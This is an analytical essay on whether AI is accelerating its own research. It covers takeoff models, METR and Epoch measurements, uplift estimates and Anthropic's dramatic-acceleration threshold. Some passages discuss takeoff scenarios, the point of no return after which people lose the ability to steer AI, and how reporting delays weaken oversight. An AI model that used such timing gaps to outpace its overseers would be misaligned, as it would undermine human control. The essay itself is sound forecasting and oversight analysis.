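At first labor is the main limit, and unlimited AI labor could raise effort tenfold. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next six take about 22, 17, 15, 14, 16 and 18 days, so progress is now fastest in the middle. If experiments were not a limit, the fifth doubling would take 5 days instead of 14. If experiments already account for half the limit at the start (0.5 in place of both 0.9 and 0.1), the doublings take 30, 30, 33, 39 and 47 days, so there is almost no acceleration.

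Training runs might also have to grow before a better algorithm is worth much. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further adds nothing until T also increases. Even if AI then invented years' worth of algorithms in a few months, capability would rise only as companies acquired more chips.

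### Training each new model

A better training method doesn't improve the AI researchers themselves until the company has trained a new model with it, which can take months. In the case with an r of 3, continuous improvement would reach infinity on day 82. Suppose instead that the company puts all its improvements into a new model every three months, and the same AI researchers work throughout each round. If no other limit gets in the way, the first new model is about 3.8 times as efficient as the original, the second is 48 times as efficient, and the third is about 28,000 times as efficient. In this example, retraining greatly delays early progress, and later progress arrives in ever larger jumps. A shortage of experiments has the opposite effect, because it hardly matters early on and slows the later doublings most.

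The delay is smaller if a company improves the tools around its current AI system, or makes that system run faster, while the next one is still in training. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms can shorten the training runs. In the Forethought estimate described earlier, with shorter runs, doubling the pace of research takes about six efficiency doublings instead of five, which lowers p only from 1.2 to about 1.17. The share of ten doublings that falls in the last tenth of the time drops from 19% to 17%.

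## Whether AI progress has sped up so far

Forecasts of a feedback loop depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, so a more direct approach is to check whether AI has already begun to improve faster. Most available measurements suggest that it has, at least on tasks with checkable answers. But a takeoff is back-loaded only if the pace keeps rising. If progress stepped up once and has been steady since, the record looks more like a curve that speeds up and then levels off.

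### Time horizons since 2024

METR has one of the longest records of AI progress, which it measures using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with 50% success. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly programming and research tasks, then gives the same tasks to the model.

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. For 2026 METR released a new version of the test, with more long tasks and without some flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new version, the horizon was now growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024.

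The newsletter Understanding AI lists the horizons of five well-known models. The last column gives the doubling time implied by each pair of neighboring rows.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
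| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

Gaps between single models are too noisy to show whether the pace is still rising. The last three rows look like a steady acceleration, but the horizon also doubled every four months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it tests some models late and skips others, which can shift the apparent date of a jump.

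The forum post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers have been putting a fast-growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning and that share can't keep growing. A developer that uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can raise the share fiftyfold, to 50%, but after that can at most double it. If the growing share explains the shorter doubling time, the time horizon record is evidence for the view that progress speeds up and then levels off, though for a more ordinary reason than Ord's floor on generation times.

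### One step or a rising pace

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a more careful test. It uses four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon, an index the researchers built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems. They used the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

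They fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola. A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so they judged each curve by its predictions. They fitted it to the data up to some date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

Progress on three of the four measures had clearly sped up compared with a single straight-line trend. Across those three, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

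This result favors a single step, because the best-fitting line for reasoning models doesn't bend upward, but the evidence isn't strong. On each measure taken alone, several curves that keep accelerating also predicted well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. The first reasoning model in the table above came out only sixteen months before the study, and a gentle curve looks much like a straight line over such a short period.

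Epoch found no speedup on WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't concentrated on training for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

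Alignment Forum commenter matheus popst points out that ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools were good enough to help researchers at AI companies, so AI can't have caused that acceleration by improving itself. The commenter thinks developers were scaling up expensive methods from a very low base, so the faster pace may be temporary. This is a good argument about 2024, but it leaves open whether AI's help with research has since begun to matter.

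### Public discoveries up to August 2026

If AI is speeding up research, people should be making more discoveries. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithms for *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* They looked for a change around January 2026 in the pace of all discoveries, including those not credited to AI.

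The change was sharpest in security. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the count went from 6 to 39 by early August. Microsoft was on course for about 2.5 times its 2025 total. The most serious flaws increased less, as did those that attackers are known to have used. One company's count of exploited vulnerabilities rose 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number of reported vulnerabilities rose 45%.

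Mathematics had probably sped up too, but Cunningham and Rush found this harder to measure. New papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though a count of papers doesn't measure how many important results there were. Cunningham and Rush also looked at several old lists of open problems and found three problems that people had solved with AI in 2026, which they called weak evidence of acceleration.

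They found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the closest of these fields to AI research. They followed seven records, including the time needed to train a small language model, the speed of a commercial optimization program and the strength of the chess program Stockfish. On fixed hardware, Stockfish has gained around 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace. The language model's training time did fall more regularly after September 2025, but only five of the improvements were credited to AI, and they made up a fairly small share of the total.

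Cunningham and Rush called this a puzzle, since AI systems had already set records on individual optimization problems. One possible reason is that companies have paid for a great deal of AI work on finding vulnerabilities. Another is that an AI company that finds a better training algorithm has good reasons to keep it secret, so public records could stay flat while research inside the companies sped up. Taken at face value, the flat records support Naam's doubts about a runaway loop. But if secrecy explains them, they fit the view that laboratories change early.

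### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Only people with access to a company's internal data could tell these explanations apart. Anthropic gave METR such access, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

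Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

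METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

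When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains and make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make the comparison with other developers misleading.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thought other causes had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This figure led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts to 2027.

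Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to avoid helping other AI developers. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine them. The redactions also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which found no obvious one that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

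Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a document published in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

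A doubled pace inside one company, while world output grows at its usual rate, is what people would expect if laboratories change early and the economy late. Revenue has responded faster than world output. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that revenue at leading AI companies is growing eightfold a year in 2026, up from 3.2-fold in 2024. The assessment doesn't yet favor a late rush over an early leveling off, because the pace would double early in both cases.

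### Whether Anthropic sped up for a new reason

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist comments on the assessment and disputes METR's explanation, arguing that the leading companies have each sped up only once. The pace of the best models on ECI roughly doubled in 2024, but almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept improving at their earlier pace until late 2025, when that pace roughly doubled too. The best models are not now improving about four times as fast as before 2024, as they should be if AI-assisted research had added a second acceleration to the earlier one.

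On this reading, Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale training for reasoning about a year after OpenAI did, and it would be a coincidence that AI was also helping with coding at the time. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is also roughly as expected, since METR's baseline period already includes OpenAI's acceleration. A weakness of this reading is that Anthropic had offered a model with a reasoning mode since February 2025, and it doesn't explain why the benefit took about eight more months to appear.

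Mowshowitz (2026) answers a slightly different objection in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Someone who looked only at public models could say that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos, its line of very large models, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, since they raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is a good reply to that objection, but nostalgebraist already accepts that Anthropic's pace has changed for good and disputes only the cause.

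METR (2026) has since identified "Model 3 Early", one of the unreleased models in its graph, as a version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Based on its tests in September, METR judged the model a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

Another commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. The scores fit quite well if we assume that Anthropic made a jump with Mythos and then improved faster than before. The table compares the estimates.

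| Choice of models or trend line | New pace compared with the old one |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Estimate before the newest internal models | about 1.7 times |
| Jump at Mythos, then a steeper line (dprkay) | 1.63 times |
| The same, with the steeper line starting ten weeks later (dprkay) | 1.69 times |

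Allowing for a jump removes about a quarter of the extra speed METR found. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace. If so, the pace is still rising, as a back-loaded path requires. dprkay also lists reasons for doubt: the error bars are wide, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment named hiring as a major cause, and people design new benchmarks in response to new models, which may push the scores toward straight lines.

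On balance, the evidence favors a lasting increase in Anthropic's pace over a single jump, but it covers too short a period to show that the pace is still increasing. Anthropic's scores should stay close to their present trend line if nostalgebraist is right, but the line should bend upward during 2027 if AI is now the main cause of the faster pace and continues to improve.

Even a doubling of the pace surprised many people who follow the subject. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

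### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, the speedup it gives human researchers (the "researcher uplift") must be much larger, perhaps tenfold.

She starts from the fact that capability depends on effective compute, which grows through both better algorithms and more training computation. AI's help has sped up only the algorithms. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, the algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Let g be the overall speed-up and s the share of ordinary progress that comes from algorithms. Then

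speed-up of algorithms = 1 + (g − 1)/s

If g is 2, this gives 3 when algorithms provide half of ordinary progress and 2.5 when they provide two-thirds. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, but she widens it to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate and AI's share of the credit are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally and that the supply of experiments hasn't sped up. Under these assumptions, research output rises with the square root of labor, so the uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore implies an uplift of 4 to 9 times.

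Finally, faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. If research effort has to double once a year to sustain the old pace, it has to double three times a year to sustain algorithmic progress three times as fast. Hiring still provides only the usual growth, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift needs to be around 10 after several months of faster progress, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

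The next table applies her first two steps to other overall speed-ups.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Uplift if algorithms give half of ordinary progress | Uplift if they give two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 25 | 16 |

The uplift is very sensitive to the first column. If AI accounts for 80% of METR's speed-up of 1.9, the uplift is around 4 to 6 before the last step. If the overall speed-up is 1.4 and all of it comes from AI, the uplift is about 3. Cotra's tenfold figure therefore depends on METR's central estimate being about right and on AI having caused most of the speed-up.

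She finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a METR experiment with AI tools from early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI, and the tools were much weaker, but the experiment is still a reason to discount the staff's estimate.

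Thomas Kwa, also of METR, had estimated the uplift from the opposite direction in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (July 2026), starting with how much code people write. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

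If researchers used to spend a fraction β of their time on coding, and they now produce M times as much code but no more of anything else, Kwa's simplest formula is

researcher uplift = M^β

If M is 8 and researchers had spent half their time on coding (β = 1/2), the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. It would be 1.7 if they had spent a quarter of their time on coding, and 4.8 if they had spent three-quarters.

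The estimated uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, which is usually the most disputed assumption. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other tasks, and AI must have made coding about 23 times faster for output to rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time on it, and a speed-up of about five is enough. Both cases give an uplift between 2.7 and 3. They agree this closely by coincidence, because M is close to e², or about 7.4, which explains his title.

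Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, below his basic estimate of 2.8, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. If AI also takes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, the uplift falls to about 2. But he counted only AI's help with coding. If AI also made the rest of research 1.3 times as fast, his basic estimate would rise to 3.2.

His data also show that the uplift was still rising in the second quarter of 2026, but more slowly than in the first. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By his simplest formula, the uplift rose from 1.6 to 2.4 and then 2.8.

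Kwa's figure is much lower than Cotra's partly because it covers only coding and stops in June, before Anthropic's newest models. Kwa and Cotra also convert uplift into overall speed differently. Kwa cites a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of AI research and development rises with researcher uplift to the power 0.55. An uplift of 3.5 is enough to double that speed, and an uplift of 10 would multiply it by about 3.5. Greenblatt's formula doesn't separately account for training computation or for discoveries getting harder, the two reasons Cotra's figure is higher.

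If Cotra is right, AI has already changed researchers' work far more than it has changed the pace of progress, let alone the economy. This strongly favors the view that laboratories change first, and it means that other inputs greatly limit progress. Under her first two steps, another tenfold rise in uplift would take the overall pace from 2 times the old rate to only about 5 times. Cotra still warns that the gains could compound quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

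### Tests of real work

The measurements that show an acceleration mostly involve tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Notes*, METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two highest-scoring models on ECI, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

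These tests show that benchmarks overstate what AI can do, but they don't show whether the pace of progress on real work has changed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, addresses this with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He compares the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time with the length predicted from their ECI scores. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. At OpenAI, the actual length also grew much more slowly than predicted between June and October.

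A constant gap would matter little for the timing of a takeoff, since two quantities can differ 33-fold and still double at the same rate. The slower growth matters more because, if it continues, progress in useful research will be more gradual than the benchmarks suggest. That would support the view that change stays spread out. But four months is a short period, and Naam compares real tasks with an extrapolation from another index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

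In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's 20 November update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the skills that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. For example, at tenfold growth a year, the time horizon would rise from 12 hours in February 2026 to 120 hours, or three working weeks, by February 2027. To measure that directly, METR would need many tasks of about that length and skilled people to spend weeks on each.

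Such tests would be very useful for telling whether the pace of progress rose once or is still rising. If it rose only once, the horizon should keep growing about tenfold a year. If the pace doubled again halfway through a year, the horizon would grow about 32-fold that year.

METR is also trying a cheaper design. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked every participant to make the same AI training program run faster. They randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

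Random assignment avoids relying on people's own estimates of how much faster they work. The speed-up is measured against Opus 4.6, a model only a few months older, so it comes on top of whatever speed-up Opus 4.6 already provided. This is some evidence that researcher uplift is still rising. But the study was a pilot with a single task, and the task suits AI unusually well because anyone can check immediately whether a program runs faster.

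### Algorithms or computing power

Cotra's tenfold figure also depends on the share of ordinary progress that comes from better algorithms. If that share is 80% instead of 50%, algorithms have to improve only 2.25 times as fast as usual to double the overall pace, and her second step gives an uplift of about 5 instead of 9.

If algorithms account for that much of AI progress, progress could more easily speed up before new chip factories are built, which would favor the views in which laboratories change quickly. But companies would still need chips to test new algorithms, so a shortage of experiments could make the pace level off well before AI systems stopped producing new ideas.

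Mistakes about training computation would also distort estimates of the returns to research (r). Overestimating a model's training computation tenfold means underestimating the efficiency of its algorithms tenfold. If outsiders' overestimates grew over time, algorithms have been improving faster than outsiders thought. In that case r may be higher than they estimated, unless the companies' spending on experiments also grew faster than outsiders assumed, by the same margin.

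## How to tell when a takeoff has begun and when it has happened

Even if METR's estimate is right and Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as it used to, people can still disagree about whether a takeoff has begun. Some date the beginning from faster AI research, some from faster economic growth, and some from the first AI system that can do a particular job. These events could be years apart, and some are much easier to confirm than others.

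### What each criterion dates

Economic doublings are the easiest criterion to state precisely. Christiano designed his test to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one, so it doesn't give a starting date. By the time world output has doubled in four years, growth has been far above its recent rate for some time. A doubling within one year comes near the end of the takeoff. Anyone can check for either doubling in public statistics, but only once it is complete.

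A growth-rate threshold needs only one year of figures. A common choice is 30% a year, about ten times the recent world rate. But a single year can mislead, because recovery from a slump can also cross the threshold. If a war cut output by a quarter and output recovered fully the next year, growth in the second year would be 33%. Counting only growth above the previous peak excludes such recoveries.

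A pace multiplier is better for dating the start of a takeoff, because AI research is likely to speed up before the economy does. But the multiplier depends on the baseline. METR's estimate for Anthropic falls when other developers' models are included, and outsiders can't recalculate it without the company's internal data.

Capability milestones can mark either end of the window. The AI Futures Project places the Automated Coder near the beginning and TED-AI near the end. An AI counts as an Automated Coder if a company would rather lose its human engineers than the AI. No company is likely to test this by laying off its engineers, so evaluators have to rely on tests and staff opinion, which can conflict. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the example of "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's capability index,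 or about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8% on that test, so even the ranking of the models depends on the measure.

The point of no return is the date that matters most to anyone who wants to reduce the risks. Kokotajlo expected people's influence to shrink gradually, which would also make this date the hardest to observe. Nobody could be sure it had passed until it was too late to act.

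The table applies these criteria to the path on which output doubles five times in 31 years, with the doublings taking 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years.

| Criterion | What it dates | When people can check it | Date on the example path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress has doubled | Start | After perhaps a year of measurements | Year 16, if applied to output growth |
| Capability milestone | Start or end, depending on the milestone | When evaluators have access to the system | None, since the path describes only output |
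| World output doubles in four years | Middle | When the doubling is complete | Year 28 |
| World output grows by 30% a year | Middle | After a full year of such growth | Passed at year 28, first full year ends at year 29 |
| World output doubles in one year | Near the end | When the doubling is complete | Year 31 |
| Point of no return | End of people's ability to steer | Afterwards, if ever | Could be any year |

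### Little to see until late

At year 24 of this path, more than three-quarters of the time has passed and two of the five doublings have happened. Output has been growing by 9% a year, which would be extraordinary for the world as a whole, but some national economies have sustained that rate for years.

The observer also has little to extrapolate from, because the doubling time has fallen only once, from 16 years to 8. It might keep halving, or growth might stay at 9%. If growth stays at 9%, output reaches 7.3 in year 31, compared with 32 on the actual path. The two paths first differ clearly in the figures for year 25, when actual growth rises to 19%.

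At year 28, the four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff passes Christiano's test, and growth rises above 30%. The first one-year doubling ends three years later, by which time output has quadrupled. If a government responded at year 28 with a law that took two years to pass and another year to come into force, the law would take effect just as the one-year doubling ended.

How much time is left at this point depends on the growth exponent p. On a hyperbolic path, a doubling that takes n years ends when n/(2^(p−1) − 1) years are left before the infinite date t*. Subtracting the time left after the one-year doubling from the time left after the four-year doubling gives

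warning time = 3/(2^(p−1) − 1) years

People have less warning between clear economic evidence and the end when growth is more back-loaded. The warning lasts about 20 years if p is 1.2, seven if p is 1.5, three if p is 2 and one if p is 3. With Roodman's estimate of 1.55 for the history of world output, it would last about six and a half years.

An observer can't tell from the date a takeoff passes the test how much time remains. The earlier path with p at 1.5 also has five doublings in 31 years and also completes its four-year doubling at year 28, but its first one-year doubling doesn't end until year 35. To tell the two paths apart, the observer would have to compare the latest doubling with earlier ones.

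A relative threshold gives much earlier warning. Output growth on the 16-8-4-2-1 path first doubles at year 16, fifteen years before the end. But a single lasting rise in growth can cross the same threshold, so an early alarm is more likely to be false. Choosing a criterion means trading warning time against certainty, and back-loading makes this tradeoff worse because the evidence becomes convincing only when little time is left.

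### Why past growth can't confirm an explosion

Ord defines an intelligence explosion as growth that approaches infinity at a finite date. He shows that even perfect measurements from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out that one is under way, unless we assume a particular formula for growth.

His argument uses the integral of dA/f(A), which gives the time a quantity A takes to become infinite. The growth measured so far contributes a finite amount to this total, so whether the total is finite depends on the part of the integral that covers levels of A nobody has yet reached.

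The example path makes this concrete. Its smooth version follows the equation

rate of change of A = A²/32

for the first 31 years, while A rises from 1 to 32. If the same equation continues to hold, A is infinite at year 32. Now suppose that the growth rate stops rising at year 31, for instance because AI developers can't shorten their training runs any further. From then on, the rate of change equals A, growth is exponential, and A is only 87 at year 32. The two futures have exactly the same first 31 years. The reverse can also happen, since a quantity could grow by a steady 3% a year for centuries and still explode later if f(A) began to rise fast enough.

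People who fit a power law to the early data avoid the problem only by assuming that the same power law will continue. Its exponent is the elasticity of growth, the percentage by which the rate of change of A rises when A rises by 1%. Ord would count an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also want to know how the elasticity has been changing, and how quickly and how far developers can shorten the generation time. A company that reported only its recent rate of progress would leave out information that matters more for what happens next.

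This result limits what we can forecast more than what we can describe. The first 31 years of the example still show that output has grown 32-fold and that its growth has sped up. If those changes are dangerous in themselves, a government doesn't need to know whether the curve would go to infinity.

### Noise, saturated tests and late reports

Ord warns that small measurement errors matter most near the boundary between growth that explodes and growth that doesn't. Suppose two quantities each take a year to double for the first time, but one has a growth exponent of 1.1 and the other 0.9. The next doubling takes 341 days with the higher exponent and 391 days with the lower one. If the exponents stay the same, the first quantity becomes infinite in just under 15 years and the second never does. To tell them apart after a single doubling, researchers would have to measure growth rates to within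 about 7%. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is far less precise than that.

Tests can also run out of difficult tasks. Of the 228 tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons, only five take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Passing or failing one of those five changes a model's score on the longest tasks by 20 percentage points. METR described its result for Claude Mythos Preview as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks" and did not give precise estimates beyond 16 hours. If progress sped up beyond that level, the test couldn't show it.

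Adding harder tasks would help, but Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean that a system did the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability. It might still be worse than people at learning on the job or at having original ideas.

Delays in data cause the largest errors when growth is fast. On the example path, an observer whose figures are always a year old underestimates current output by a year's growth. True output is 4% above the latest figure at year 16, 19% above it at year 28, and twice the latest figure at year 31.

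A similar delay occurred in AI research this year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described the company's models as of 15 July. METR published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after that date. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons double every 110 days, slightly less than the delay. If the trend continued, a developer whose best model could do 20-hour tasks on 15 July had one that could do 41-hour tasks when the review came out. If the doubling time fell to 55 days and the delay stayed the same, the time horizon would have more than quadrupled. These figures extend an older trend beyond the range that METR can measure well, so they are a better guide to the size of the problem than to the capability of Anthropic's models.

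Some of this delay has good reasons. In July Anthropic began to allow up to 30 days between the date a risk report covers and its publication, so that the reports could be thorough. METR also needed time for its own investigation, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information before publication. Mowshowitz remarks that a report a month out of date would have seemed fine a year ago. In another example of delay, METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although the observations dated from 23 September, 47 days earlier.

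Unreleased models add to the delay. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic planned to keep Model 2 internal. Brinsa notes that an unreleased model can already be helping with research on its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation. METR partly solved this by asking when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees, though it didn't try the unreleased models itself.

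These delays matter most if the window is short. In Gan's 18-month simulation, the pace of progress doubles after seven months. METR had about a year of scores after the apparent change in Anthropic's pace. If evaluators in the simulation needed a year of data after the doubling, they would be sure of it in month 19, one month after TED-AI. They would probably notice sooner, since the pace keeps rising. But to leave governments much time to act, they would have to report the doubling while the evidence was still weak.

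### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has to make this kind of decision under its own rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version in force since 8 July has a threshold for automated research and development, which the company will consider met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has two conditions:

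- **Doubled progress.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.
- **Automation as a cause.** It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

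Anthropic counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two years did before. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow threefold a year, effective compute grew ninefold, and doubled progress would mean 81-fold growth. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, as much as they used to in three years. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

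The July version also settles a case that had come up in the company's discussions, in which progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI's help brings it back to the old pace. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, but the trend hasn't changed. Anthropic doesn't count this as dramatic acceleration, because the trend might simply continue. That makes sense for a threshold meant to capture the onset of runaway improvement, but it also means that AI could come to do most of the research before the company declared the threshold met on this ground. If the forces slowing progress then stopped getting stronger, progress could accelerate with little warning.

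Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and revised the details in April and again in July. It also says it may make sense to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure.

The need for an earlier warning had already come up in May, when METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but thought the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at estimating such things. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More importantly, METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

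By August the question was how much AI had already sped up research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's main software. Anthropic still publicly put the speed-up below a factor of two, but according to Brinsa, the private version of its report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

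The public statements changed quickly after that. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated in its late-September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that the speed-up was at least 1.5. Cotra quotes a securities filing from the beginning of November in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. A few days later, METR published its review of the August risk report. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. On 6 November, Cotra went further, writing that from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed it.

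Cotra has a good case based on METR's central figures. The pace has doubled, probably mostly because of AI, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead.

A strict reader of the policy could still object that, without the other causes of the acceleration, AI's contribution is a factor of only about 1.7. Progress would then have doubled compared with the past, but not compared with what Anthropic could expect without AI. The company might meet the condition anyway, because it only has to expect a doubling, and a pace that is still rising could reach that level soon.

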